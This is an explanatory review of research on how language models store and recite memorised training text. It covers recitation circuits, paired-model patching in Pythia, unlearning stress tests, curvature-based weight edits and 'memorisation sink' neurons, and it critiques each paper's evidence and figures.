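The decision circuit worked well on the continuation prompts. The unpatched model predicted the next token correctly 97% of the time when the memorised token was already in place. When the researchers patched the circuit's 141 edges with values from the diverging branch, accuracy fell to 12.9%, about the same as after swapping the whole prompt (13.3%). The remaining 13% is probably due to coincidence rather than memory. On at least a tenth of the pairs, both branches have the same next token, so the model can predict the memorised token correctly while following the diverging branch.

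In the opposite direction, giving the same edges values from the memorised branch restored the memorised token in 69% of cases, and doing this for a larger decision circuit of 332 edges restored it in 88%.

The 14-edge continuation circuit transferred poorly. On the decision prompts, it closed only 41% of the gap between the two tokens, and it did so by lowering both logits. The memorised token's logit fell from 11.66 to 8.68, while the other token's fell further, from 13.02 to 7.70. The log-probabilities in the paper imply that both tokens became at least about a million times less likely, so some third token was probably the most likely. In the reverse test, where the patch should have raised the logit of the model's usual token, the paper reports a score of 0.38, but its logits give −0.38 because the patch lowered that token's logit. Larger continuation circuits did better, but the best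 reached only 0.73.

Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that can start a recitation can also keep it going, but other circuits can only continue one that has already started.

### Code, email and web text

The researchers next tried both circuits on other parts of the Pile, but they lacked the computing power to test more than the continuation task. It is therefore unknown whether the decision to recite uses the same edges in other kinds of text. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model's top choice was the memorised token. The first three columns of figures are for prompts on the memorised branch, where the patch should stop the recitation, and the last three are for prompts on the diverging branch, where it should bring the recitation back.

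| Text | Memorised branch: no patch | Decision circuit | Continuation circuit | Diverging branch: no patch | Decision circuit | Continuation circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (GitHub) | 77.6 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 50.0 | 31.5 |
| Email (Enron) | 86.4 | 3.3 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 51.5 | 22.8 |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 90.5 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 47.4 | 23.8 |

Stopping transferred almost completely. Inducing transferred only in part, and better with the decision circuit, which restored the memorised token about half the time.

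The paper's main text gives 23.8% for how well the continuation circuit induces recitation on Common Crawl, but its appendix gives 8.15%. The detailed results support the main text. The appendix mislabels 8.15% as accuracy on the memorised token, when it is how often the model still produced its own diverging token, which a successful patch should reduce.

The same confusion between measures explains why the faithfulness scores for induction stayed high. The scores measure how much less often the model predicts the diverging token. On Common Crawl, that rate fell from 82% to 8%, giving a score of about 0.96. But the model predicted the memorised token less than a quarter of the time, and in at least 68% of cases it predicted neither token.

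Stopping a recitation often had a similar result. After patches disrupted the continuation circuit on Common Crawl, at least 77% of the model's top choices were neither the memorised token nor the expected alternative. Disrupting any one necessary component can stop the model from choosing the memorised token, so the transfer of stopping is weaker evidence of a shared memorisation mechanism than it seems. Applying the same patches to text the model has not memorised would show how much of the effect is general disruption.

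### A trigger and a store?

Lasy and colleagues propose that recitation was so easy to stop because a small trigger circuit controls when the model uses memorised content, while the content itself is spread widely through the model. This would reconcile their results with those of Stoehr's team, who found memorised passages fairly resistant to changes in the prompt and hard to overwrite. If the proposal is right, developers might prevent recitation more easily by disabling triggers than by erasing what is stored.

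The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiments give it little direct support. Neither prompt in a decision pair leads to a recitation. The model departs from the text of the fencer's article, and it has not memorised the sprinter's. The circuit that distinguishes the two prompts may only register whether a full stop or "who" is more likely after a description of an athlete. The continuation pairs have a related problem, because their two prompts differ only in the last token. Fourteen edges that pass the identity of this token ("field" or "politician") to later layers might be enough to distinguish them. A model could probably predict "hockey" after "Pakistani field" without having memorised an article.

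Many of the published examples are short biographies of athletes with nearly identical wording. Some of the 4,047 passages may therefore follow a template that the model can complete without having memorised the particular article.

The circuits also failed when the researchers replaced the values from the paired prompts with zeros or averages. Patching the decision circuit with zeros put the memorised token ahead by only 1.04 logits, and with averages by 2.2 to 2.4, compared with 4.1 in the original test. For the continuation circuit, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.15% on both the memorised and diverging tokens. If the model had only switched branches, it would still have been right on the pairs where both branches share a next token, so the replacements seem to have broken its predictions altogether. Lasy and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural values. That is a reasonable defence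 of the circuits, but the evidence for them still comes from one way of pairing prompts in one model of 125 million parameters.

A better test would use biographies that the model has not memorised, in which a full stop and "who" are again almost equally likely as the next token. If patching the 141 edges makes the full stop more likely than "who" there too, the circuit is selecting between two tokens. If the patch works only before memorised passages, the circuit must carry something specific to them.

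The researchers also measured only the next token, so the test should let the model continue past it. One run would patch the decision circuit for a single token, then let the model generate the next 50 without the patch. Another would skip the patch and just add the full stop to the prompt. We already know that adding the token works for at least one step, because the continuation prompts are made that way and the model then follows the training text 97% of the time. If the model recites equally well in both runs, we don't need to assume a trigger beyond the token itself.

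The reverse test would keep the memorised token in place and patch the circuit with values from an unmemorised passage that ends in the same token, so that the patch could not work by changing the last token. If the recitation stopped, but a longer prompt still produced the rest of the passage, that would be good evidence that the trigger is separate from the store.

### Evidence from larger models

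Some work from 2026, using other methods, supports a shared bottleneck in small models. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied 64 passages that each model had memorised, half of which occurred more than five times in the training data. They set the weights of individual attention heads to zero in three layers that their analysis of training had picked out. In Pythia-1B, most heads made little difference, but without head 0 in the first layer the model could recite only six of the passages.

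This head is unlikely to be a trigger in Lasy and colleagues' sense. A head in the first layer reads only token embeddings, so it can hardly recognise a passage by itself, though it may pass on information that later layers need to recognise one. Removing it also raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.25, a 28% rise in perplexity. The search found no comparable head in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more. Eichin and colleagues suspect that these models use a more refined mechanism with several copies.

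Chen and colleagues found a similar trend in the share of heads that matter across domains. In Pythia-1B, 1.6% of heads were among the most important fifth in every domain they tested. The share was 0.1% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version and zero in the 12-billion-parameter version. Larger Pythia models seem to have fewer places where one intervention would stop every recitation. The pattern is not universal, since the share was 3.1% in OLMo2-32B.

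Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer. Later layers partly corrected for this noise, but less well for memorised sequences than for others. The researchers propose that early layers prepare a recitation and late layers turn it into confident predictions. Their account applies this division at every token, whereas Lasy and colleagues distinguish the first memorised token from those that follow.

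A recitation may not have a single start at all. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compared a model with a reference model that had seen less of the text in question. For each token $x_t$, they computed

$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give "is" a high probability, so its score is close to zero. The digits score highly if only one model has learned them. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the highest-scoring 10% of positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive score. In the one combination with a description of the spacing, 61% of the runs of positive scores were a single token long.

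These scores measure a model's advantage over the reference, and Zhang, Shang and Li warn against reading the runs as the lengths of memorised spans. Still, the pattern suggests that a model relies on having seen the text at many scattered points in a recitation, and produces much of the text between them by ordinary prediction. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise argues that recitation is hard to prevent because it is entangled with general language modelling.

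If so, a model would have to get through a series of such points to keep reciting, and it could lose the passage at any of them.

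## Is memorised text stored apart from general language ability?

A language model uses both memory and ordinary prediction to recite a passage, and researchers disagree about how separate the two are. Some think certain weights or components are dedicated to memorised text, so developers could remove a passage by finding and disabling the ones that store it. Others think the model reconstructs the passage with features it learned for language in general, so removing the passage would damage other abilities too.

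*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) presents the main case that models reconstruct memorised text using their general language ability. The strongest evidence for separate storage comes from later work on the curvature of the loss, where researchers looked for memorised text in directions in weight space instead of in particular layers or neurons.

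### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Huang and colleagues took partly trained Pythia models and continued training each one in two ways. The control model trained on the next part of the original data. The treatment model trained on the same data, except that new passages replaced some of the examples at regular intervals. The 100 new passages, each 256 tokens long, came from material published after the Pile's cutoff date. Comparing the two models shows approximately what a model would do if it had never seen a passage, without the hundreds of training runs that the counterfactual definition of memorisation normally requires.

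Models that had trained for longer before the passages appeared memorised longer stretches of them. In nearly every case, the models also memorised normal passages better than the same tokens in shuffled order. This counts against the idea that a model simply stores each passage under a unique identifier, since shuffled text has plenty of rare token combinations that could serve as identifiers. But neither result shows that memory and general ability share the same weights, because a model that already predicts much of a passage has less of it left to store.

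Some apparent memorisation turned out not to be memorisation of a particular passage at all. In a sample of text that Pythia-6.9B could recite, 6% of the sequences occurred less than once in five million training examples, so the model seemed to have learned them from one or two exposures. Huang and colleagues sorted these by hand:

- 54% followed a template, with the variable parts usually given in the prompt.
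- 21% were variants of other text, differing in spacing, punctuation or wording.
- 17% continued a pattern, such as a numbered list.
- 8% combined common phrases according to a rule that the prompt made clear.

A version of the model saved before it was trained on one of these sequences could often already produce that sequence, or something very close. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) likewise found that many of the documents a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model could complete verbatim were licences and other boilerplate.

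Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures directly by inserting a passage once and measuring the longest stretch the model could then reproduce. With 128 examples in each training batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 12 tokens on average at its peak, and 5 for shuffled text. Larger batches gave shorter stretches, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. *Position* (2026), a paper by Biderman, Khan and colleagues on studying how models learn during training, cites newer experiments that also support the need for substantial repetition.

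Models can also memorise a text without ever seeing an exact copy of it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted copies of a new text of about 1,000 characters. In one version of the experiment, they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy with random ones, choosing different positions each time. Even a model with 500 million parameters could then recite the original. This is reconstruction in a different sense from the one Huang and colleagues propose, because the model pieced the text together from the corrupted copies and not from a general knowledge of English.

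### Which recited tokens depend on the prompt?

If the prompt caused the model to retrieve a stored passage as a unit, every recited token should depend on the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this with activation patching. Partway through a recitation, they replaced the residual stream at one prompt token and one layer with values from a random passage, then checked whether the next memorised token changed.

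Some tokens in the recitation depended on the prompt, and their share fell as the recitation went on. The others often followed from nearby grammar, as a closing bracket follows from an opening one. Tokens in passages with little structure relied more on rare words in the prompt. Most of the dependencies involved the middle layers, where the residual stream represents more than the identity of individual tokens. No single part of the prompt's representation carried the whole passage.

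The larger model's behaviour also suggests that the trigger for recitation is fairly abstract. Pythia-6.9B recites the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in which Mr and Mrs Dursley of number four, Privet Drive, are proud to be perfectly normal. It still produced the memorised ending when the prompt placed them on Oak Street, or described Mr and Mrs Weasley as "residing at four Privet Drive". But when the prompt changed only the surname to Weasley and kept the rest of the original wording, the model instead wrote that the couple were expecting their first child.

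Huang and colleagues conclude that the model memorises information about some of the tokens and fills in the rest by ordinary prediction. This is plausible, but a token that does not depend on the prompt may still be recalled from memory. By the thirtieth token of a recitation, the model can also use the previous 29, and these may be enough to retrieve the next memorised word. A better measure of ordinary prediction is how often the control model gets the token right. In the 160-million-parameter pair, the control model correctly predicted about 25% of 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences. The other three quarters depended on what the treatment model had learned from the inserted text.

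### Swapping layers between the models

To look for that difference, Huang and colleagues patched activations from the treatment model into the control model, leaving out the tokens that the control model could already predict. For an MLP layer *i*, they compared three patches. The first supplied the treatment model's activations around the layer but left the layer's own input unchanged. The second also supplied its input, so that the control model's weights processed what the treatment model would have given them. The third supplied its output, which the treatment model's weights had computed. If $p_{\text{none}}$, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the shares of cases in which the control model then produced the memorised token, the score is

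$$R_i = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose the three shares are 10%, 40% and 60%. The layer's output adds 50 percentage points, and the control model's weights can supply 30 of them, so $R_i$ is 0.6. A score of 1 would mean that the control layer adds as much as the original layer, even though it was not trained on the passage.

Most MLP and attention layers scored above 0.5. The exceptions were MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4 (counting from zero, in a 12-layer model), which scored around 0.3. These layers probably store some of the memorised information. Their position early in the model fits the gradient results of Stoehr's team. Even in these layers, about 30% of the contribution worked with the control model's weights, so Huang and colleagues argue that the memorised part would be hard to isolate.

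The scores are weaker evidence for reconstruction than they appear. Both models started from the same weights and trained on almost the same data, so any given layer should be similar in both. The test also swapped only one layer at a time. Replacing every layer would produce the control model, which cannot recite these passages, so the differences across layers must together account for the missing memory. A passage stored as small changes in many layers would therefore produce high scores throughout. The patches could also make the control model produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row.

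Another experiment suggests that the MLP layers store memorised text. Huang and colleagues inserted passages into the training data while training only the MLP weights, only the attention weights or all of the weights. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model with frozen attention weights still memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the fully trainable model. It could evidently reuse attention patterns learned from other text. When a passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, neither partly frozen model memorised a sequence.

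Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that MLP layers are strictly necessary for memorisation. That may be too strong, because the MLP layers in these models hold about twice as many weights as the attention heads (35% of the total versus 17%). More repetition might also have let the attention weights memorise something. But the result helps explain why disabling attention heads can stop a model reciting a text even if the heads store little of it.

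### Stress tests for unlearning

If many different prompts can trigger a passage, an unlearning method that suppresses it after one prompt may leave it stored in the model. Huang and colleagues tested three methods on passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised. Gradient ascent changes all the weights to make the passage less likely. Sparse fine-tuning, which Stoehr's team had used, does the same but changes only 0.1% of the weights. Neuron pruning switches off 0.1% of the neurons, chosen with a learned mask.

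For each passage, the researchers then tried about 1,000 variants of the 50-token prompt. Some started later in the passage, some continued up to 20 tokens further into it, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows how many tokens the model reproduced exactly with the best variant of each kind, averaged across passages.

| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
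|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages the model could recite in full (all 50 tokens) rose from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning held up better, but it often made the model repeat itself or produce other poor text.

In one case, gradient ascent had stopped the model from reciting a standard notice about unpublished California court opinions. Replacing the words "NOT TO BE" at the start of the prompt with "stay" brought the notice back word for word. The model still contained the text, and gradient ascent had blocked only one way of reaching it.

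The best of 1,000 attempts gives a higher figure than a single attempt, so the increase partly reflects a more thorough search. That is reasonable for a privacy test, since an attacker can also try many prompts. The results are weaker evidence about how the model stores the text, because a method might fail to remove a passage either because the passage depends on general-purpose weights that the method could not change safely or because the method missed a dedicated store.

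### Curvature and shared directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire looked for a separation between memorised text and general language ability that does not follow the boundaries of layers or neurons. They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which describes how steeply the model's error rises as its weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance δ in a direction with curvature *h* raises the loss by about ½*h*δ².

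Suppose a model has memorised 100 items, and the loss on each item has a curvature of 100 in a direction of its own and zero in the other items' directions. Averaged over all the items, the curvature in each of these directions is only 1. A shared direction, used for grammar, has a curvature of 5 on every item, so its average is also 5. A shift of 0.1 in one item's own direction would raise the loss on that item by 0.5, but the average loss by only 0.005. The same shift in the shared direction would raise the average loss by 0.025.

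Earlier research associated memorised examples with high curvature. The curvature is high for each individual item but low on average, because different items depend on different directions. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected memorised text to depend on the directions with the lowest average curvature, which is consistent with the earlier research.

The example works only if each item has its own direction. If 20 of the 100 items were copies of the same passage and shared a direction, that direction's average curvature would be 20, higher than the grammar direction's. Text that appears very often in training could therefore look like a general ability.

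Computing every curvature directly is impractical. A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and the full table of curvatures for them (here the Fisher information matrix, *F*) would have a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC:

$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$$

Here *a* is the vector of activations entering the matrix, *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of *G* by every entry of *A*. In this example, *G* and *A* together have only two million entries.

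The approximation works because the gradient for the weight from input *j* to output *i* is $g_i a_j$. The exact matrix contains averages of products such as $g_i a_j g_k a_l$. K-FAC replaces each average with the average of $g_i g_k$ multiplied by the average of $a_j a_l$, which is accurate if the gradients and activations vary independently.

### Removing the low-curvature directions

The edit rewrites a weight matrix *W* as a sum of components, each with its own curvature, and keeps only those with the most. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the eigenvectors of *G* and *A*, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, then the component $u_i v_j^\top$ has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The edited matrix is

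$$W' = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} (u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top$$

where *S* contains the components with the highest curvature, added in order until they account for a chosen share of the total. For example, if the eigenvalues of *G* are 4 and 1 and those of *A* are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total, so an edit that keeps 60% of the curvature would remove the other three.

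Merullo and colleagues estimated *G* and *A* from about 20 million tokens of training text. They kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. Unlike most unlearning methods, theirs calculates the edit without a forget set, although they used known memorised passages to choose which layers to change.

They compared it with two other edits. BalancedSubnet uses a set of memorised passages to learn which individual MLP weights to switch off. The other uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into components by size and discards the smallest, without using any data. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the training passages, the model had to produce 48 correct tokens after a 64-token prompt. For the quotations, which were famous sayings that BalancedSubnet had not trained on, it had to produce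 only the last 8 tokens. The last column measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better.

| Model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The curvature edit removed most recitation of both kinds, including text that nobody had targeted. On average, about 70% of the tokens would have needed correcting to restore a training passage, so occasional slips do not explain the change. Memorised text must therefore depend heavily on weight components that matter less for most other text. The separation is incomplete, since perplexity rose by 20%.

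Whether curvature is the best way to find these components is less clear. The SVD edit did almost exactly as well on this model, with slightly lower perplexity, although it produced odd text in 2 of 20 published samples. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on a 1-billion-parameter model, which could still recite 27.7% of quotations after that edit, compared with 39.6% after the SVD edit.

The model edited with BalancedSubnet failed on many memorised prompts by repeating the word "measure" over and over, but it usually continued other text normally. It must therefore still have been able to distinguish memorised prompts from others.

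The edits also only partly passed a version of Huang and colleagues' stress test. With shifted prompts, the average exact match after the curvature edit rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. Merullo and colleagues describe the edit as more robust than the older methods. The absolute increase was smaller than for those methods, but the match length doubled, a slightly larger proportional increase than for gradient ascent. Merullo's team does not claim to have removed the memories completely and expects that further training could bring some of them back.

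Even with an ordinary prompt, the edited 7-billion-parameter model could still reproduce some very well-known text. It could continue the preamble to the US Constitution, but it no longer continued "Double, double toil and trouble" correctly. This would be expected if text that appears in thousands of documents comes to have high average curvature, but two examples are too few to test that.

### What else goes with the memorised text

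If low-curvature directions held only memorised passages, removing them would not affect the model's performance on other tasks. The table shows the edited model's scores on several of these tasks, in per cent.

| Task | Original | After the curvature edit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Science questions, with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| TriviaQA, with a Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
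| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |

The model was still good at using facts given in the prompt but worse at recalling facts from its weights. Recall fell most for rare kinds of facts. Accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed.

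Arithmetic suffered even more than most fact recall. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original model and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised individual sums, or that exact calculation may need precise mechanisms that few other inputs use, but they could not determine which. If the second explanation is right, the edit removes rarely used mechanisms, whether or not they involve memorisation.

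The edit separates weight components that many inputs share from those that only a few inputs use. Memorised passages depend mostly on the second group, but so do rare facts and some arithmetic. A developer who used the edit to stop a model from reciting novels would also remove some of the model's knowledge of company executives.

### Spread across components, separate by direction

Merullo and colleagues describe memorisation as hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed, which seems to contradict their success in removing it. The two are compatible because a direction in weight space usually combines many weights. Take a model with just two weights, 5 and 1, and write them as

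$$(5, 1) = 3\,(1, 1) + 2\,(1, -1)$$

Suppose a model has two weights, (5, 1), and that general language ability depends on the direction (1, 1) and a memorised passage on (1, −1). Both weights contribute to both abilities. The weights equal 3 (1, 1) + 2 (1, −1), so general ability starts at 3. Setting the first weight to zero leaves (0, 1), which is 0.5 (1, 1) − 0.5 (1, −1), so general ability falls to 0.5. Removing only the memorised direction leaves (3, 3), and general ability stays at 3. Someone who examined the weights one at a time would wrongly conclude that memory and general ability were inseparable.

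Head-pruning experiments by Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that recitation depends on many components that other tasks don't need. If so, memorised text can also be separable from general language ability in a coarser way.

Eichin and colleagues removed far fewer weights. They estimated how much each weight had helped the model learn 64 memorised passages, then set the most influential ones to zero, excluding the input embeddings. In Pythia-1B, zeroing about 20,000 weights (0.002%) was enough to stop nearly all recitation. The smaller interventions raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1.

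These results support the view that memorised text can be separated from general language ability, but they are more about how the model uses that text than where it stores it. Eichin and colleagues removed weights mostly from attention layers, and those weights may have helped to retrieve text stored elsewhere. The researchers also did not test whether rephrased or longer prompts would make the model produce the passages again.

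### Where the separation breaks down

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) tested the curvature account with the exact Fisher matrix of each layer, because K-FAC is only an approximation. Computing the exact matrix is feasible only for small models. The researchers trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which the classifiers could learn only by memorising.

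In the first layer, keeping the 45 or so directions with the highest curvature preserved almost all the accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose and fell together, however many directions were kept. Whether memorised content is separable can therefore depend on the layer.

The separation can also depend on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they measured curvature only on correctly labelled photographs, high-curvature directions in a layer near the end of the network separated the true labels from the memorised false ones. The separation was much weaker when they included the mislabelled photographs. This suggests that an edit to a language model might work better if developers first removed duplicated passages from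 the text they used to estimate curvature, but the experiment did not cover language.

They also trained small transformers to infer a hidden rule from examples in the prompt. When the set of rules was limited, the models eventually memorised them and became worse at inferring new ones. Removing low-curvature directions from an MLP layer reversed about half of that decline, but the models lost the memorised rules. The same edit to an attention layer only made the models worse, which fits Huang and colleagues' frozen-heads experiment.

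None of this makes it possible to delete a chosen item, and Bernstein and colleagues therefore distinguish their edit from unlearning. They also found that, even in their small network, memorised items can overlap rather than each having a separate direction. When they removed the nine directions to which the network's output for a single noise image was most sensitive, average accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. Removing nine directions for a normal photograph barely affected other photographs.

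Huang and colleagues' paired models would allow a more direct test in language models. Researchers could subtract the control model's weights from the treatment model's to find what training on the inserted passages had changed, split that difference into high- and low-curvature parts, and remove each in turn. If removing the low-curvature part stopped the recitation, even with shifted and reworded prompts, and left the loss on other text unchanged, the passages would be separable in the sense that matters for unlearning. If the recitation continued until the high-curvature part was also removed, the case for reconstruction would be much stronger.

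## How does training decide where memorised content goes and how long it lasts?

Gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the error on the current text, and nothing in ordinary training keeps memorised passages in separate weights from grammar. Researchers can alter the training process to test explanations of storage that experiments on a finished model only suggest.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first compared two kinds of repeated text in models of about 344 million parameters trained on short children's stories. One model saw 100 of the stories 128 times each. Another saw repeated stories with a string of random tokens attached to each. They used Hard Concrete and integrated gradients to find the neurons responsible for the memorisation, then switched those neurons off. Removing the natural stories damaged the model's general predictions more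 than removing the random strings did. The difference was largest with integrated gradients, which removed the random strings easily but the stories only with difficulty.

### Entangled and disentangled solutions

To explain this, Ghosal and colleagues use a simplified model in which a matrix *W* turns the features of a text into a prediction. Some features are general and occur in many texts. Others identify a particular text, and ordinary texts do not share those of the memorised passage. If *W\** is the smallest matrix that fits the ordinary texts, a disentangled solution memorises the passage by adding a single term:

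$$W_{\text{dis}} = W^* + c\,u v^\top$$

Here *v* is a direction among the identifying features, *u* is the direction in which the output must change, and *c* sets the size of the change. Ordinary texts have no component along *v*, so deleting this term would not affect the predictions on them. (The paper's formal definition places *v* among the general features, but its explanation and proof only work if *v* is among the identifying ones.) An entangled solution fits the same data by spreading the change over the directions that *W\** already uses and one new direction.

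The theorem states that gradient descent does not reach the disentangled solution. The proof relies on an earlier result that, from certain starting points, a two-layer linear network converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Spreading a change across separate directions reduces this sum. One change of size 1 adds 1, while four changes of size 1/4 add 4 × 1/16 = 1/4.

Suppose an output should be 1 for the memorised passage and 0 for an ordinary text. The two texts share a general feature and each has its own identifying feature, and every feature present has a value of 1. The disentangled solution puts a weight of 1 on the passage's identifying feature and 0 on the rest, so its sum of squares is 1. Weights of 1/3 on the general feature, 2/3 on the passage's identifying feature and −1/3 on the other text's also give the right outputs, with a sum of squares of 2/3.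 Gradient descent would reach the second solution. Deleting the passage's identifying weight would then leave a third of the memory behind, and deleting the general weight too would change the output for the ordinary text. If the passage were a random string without the general feature, the disentangled solution would have the smallest sum of squares.

The theorem rules out complete separation, but the overlap could still be slight. If the example had 98 ordinary texts instead of one, each with its own identifying feature, the general weight would fall from 1/3 to 1/100. The proof also assumes that a suitable entangled solution can fit all the training data, and it covers a linear network, not a transformer. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that natural passages are hard to separate.

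### Memorisation sinks

Ghosal and colleagues first tried to force a separation by updating one set of MLP neurons only on the repeated stories and the rest only on all other stories, much as LACUNA confined personal details to chosen weights. The model's general predictions were worse than after standard training, and removing the first set made them worse still. Both sets had been active throughout training, so the second had adapted to the first one's output. A model may therefore depend on the neurons that store a passage even when researchers know exactly which ones they are.

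Their second design uses memorisation sinks, which are neurons that switch on only for certain sequences. In each MLP layer, 70% of the neurons are shared, meaning they are active on every text, and the other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each sequence has an ID that determines which 30% of the pool it activates. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, each story uses about 2,870 shared neurons and 370 sinks. It activates the same sinks every time it appears, although other stories use some of them too. Training updates both the shared neurons and the active sinks, so the design doesn't force the memory into the sinks.

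It should accumulate there anyway because the sinks suffer less interference. In simplified form, the amount of a passage that a group of neurons retains is

$$M \approx k a - p\,(N - k)\,b$$

where *k* of the *N* training steps are on the passage, *a* is the gain from each of them, *b* is the loss from a step on another text that activates the neurons, and *p* is the share of other texts that do so. Suppose the passage appears once in 40 steps, with *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.2. Shared neurons, for which *p* is 1, retain 10 − 7.8 = 2.2. Sinks with *p* = 0.3 retain about 7.7.

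When the researchers switched off all the sinks, the loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorised them. On new stories, the loss was about the same as after standard training and lower than in a model trained without the repeated stories. The shared neurons evidently held what the model had learned about language in general from the repeated stories, while the sinks held much of what was specific to each one.

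The effect also appeared in models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly other text. After standard training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap, but some memory remained in the shared weights. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss rather than recitation, so it is unclear how many stories the models could still recite. They also did not test deliberate attempts to extract the stories.

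This is a stronger causal test than disabling neurons in a finished model, because the researchers assigned the sinks before training. Giving a story the wrong ID on 10% of its appearances made little difference, but at 50% the sinks isolated much less of the memory, as the interference account predicts. The experiment shows that MLP neurons can store passages this way, but ordinary models have no protected neurons, so it doesn't show that they normally do. The method also needs to recognise repeated documents. In the larger models, each document's ID was a hash of its tokens, so near-copies would probably get different sinks.

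### Removing one source at a time

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, adapted the sinks so that a developer could remove one source and keep the others. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and an article's title determined which 100 sinks it used. Two articles would share 1.25 sinks per layer on average, even if they covered similar subjects.

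To unlearn an article, the researchers ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. They tested recall by comparing the probability of the correct answer with the average probability of plausible wrong ones, and used a model retrained without the article as a baseline. Switching off the article's sinks removed the facts that the retrained model did not know, but kept those that appeared in several articles or that the retrained model could infer. Gradient ascent and NPO, two standard unlearning methods, damaged related facts about as quickly as the target facts.

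A second model of the same size was trained with the seven Harry Potter books as one source and a collection of web text divided into 5,000 others. With the Harry Potter sinks off, its loss on the books matched that of a model never trained on them. When both were then trained on part of the books, it relearned the rest no faster than the other model learned it. The same training reversed unlearning by NPO within ten steps. The relearning result is the more convincing evidence of removal, since hidden traces of the books should have made them easier to relearn.

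General ability did not suffer noticeably. The model averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard transformer with the same number of parameters. The main drawback is that developers have to define the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a request that doesn't match any of them. The program must also choose which source's sinks to activate for each prompt. The researchers did not test much larger models, or whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

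Switching sinks off leaves the information in the weights. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that setting an article's sinks to zero would remove it permanently, but other articles share those neurons. Each deletion would remove 1.25% of the pool of sink neurons, so deleting 80 randomly chosen articles would remove about 63% of it. This would damage the model's memory of many articles that nobody had asked to remove.

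### How passages form and fade in ordinary training

Without protected neurons, a passage's survival depends on how the rest of the training data affects it. Eichin and colleagues followed their 64 memorised passages through the training of Pythia models and compared them with 64 passages that the models had not memorised. In Pythia-1B, the loss on memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the data fell below that of the comparison passages after 256 steps. For rarer memorised passages, this took about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of tokens in memorised passages, almost twice the rate for the comparison passages.

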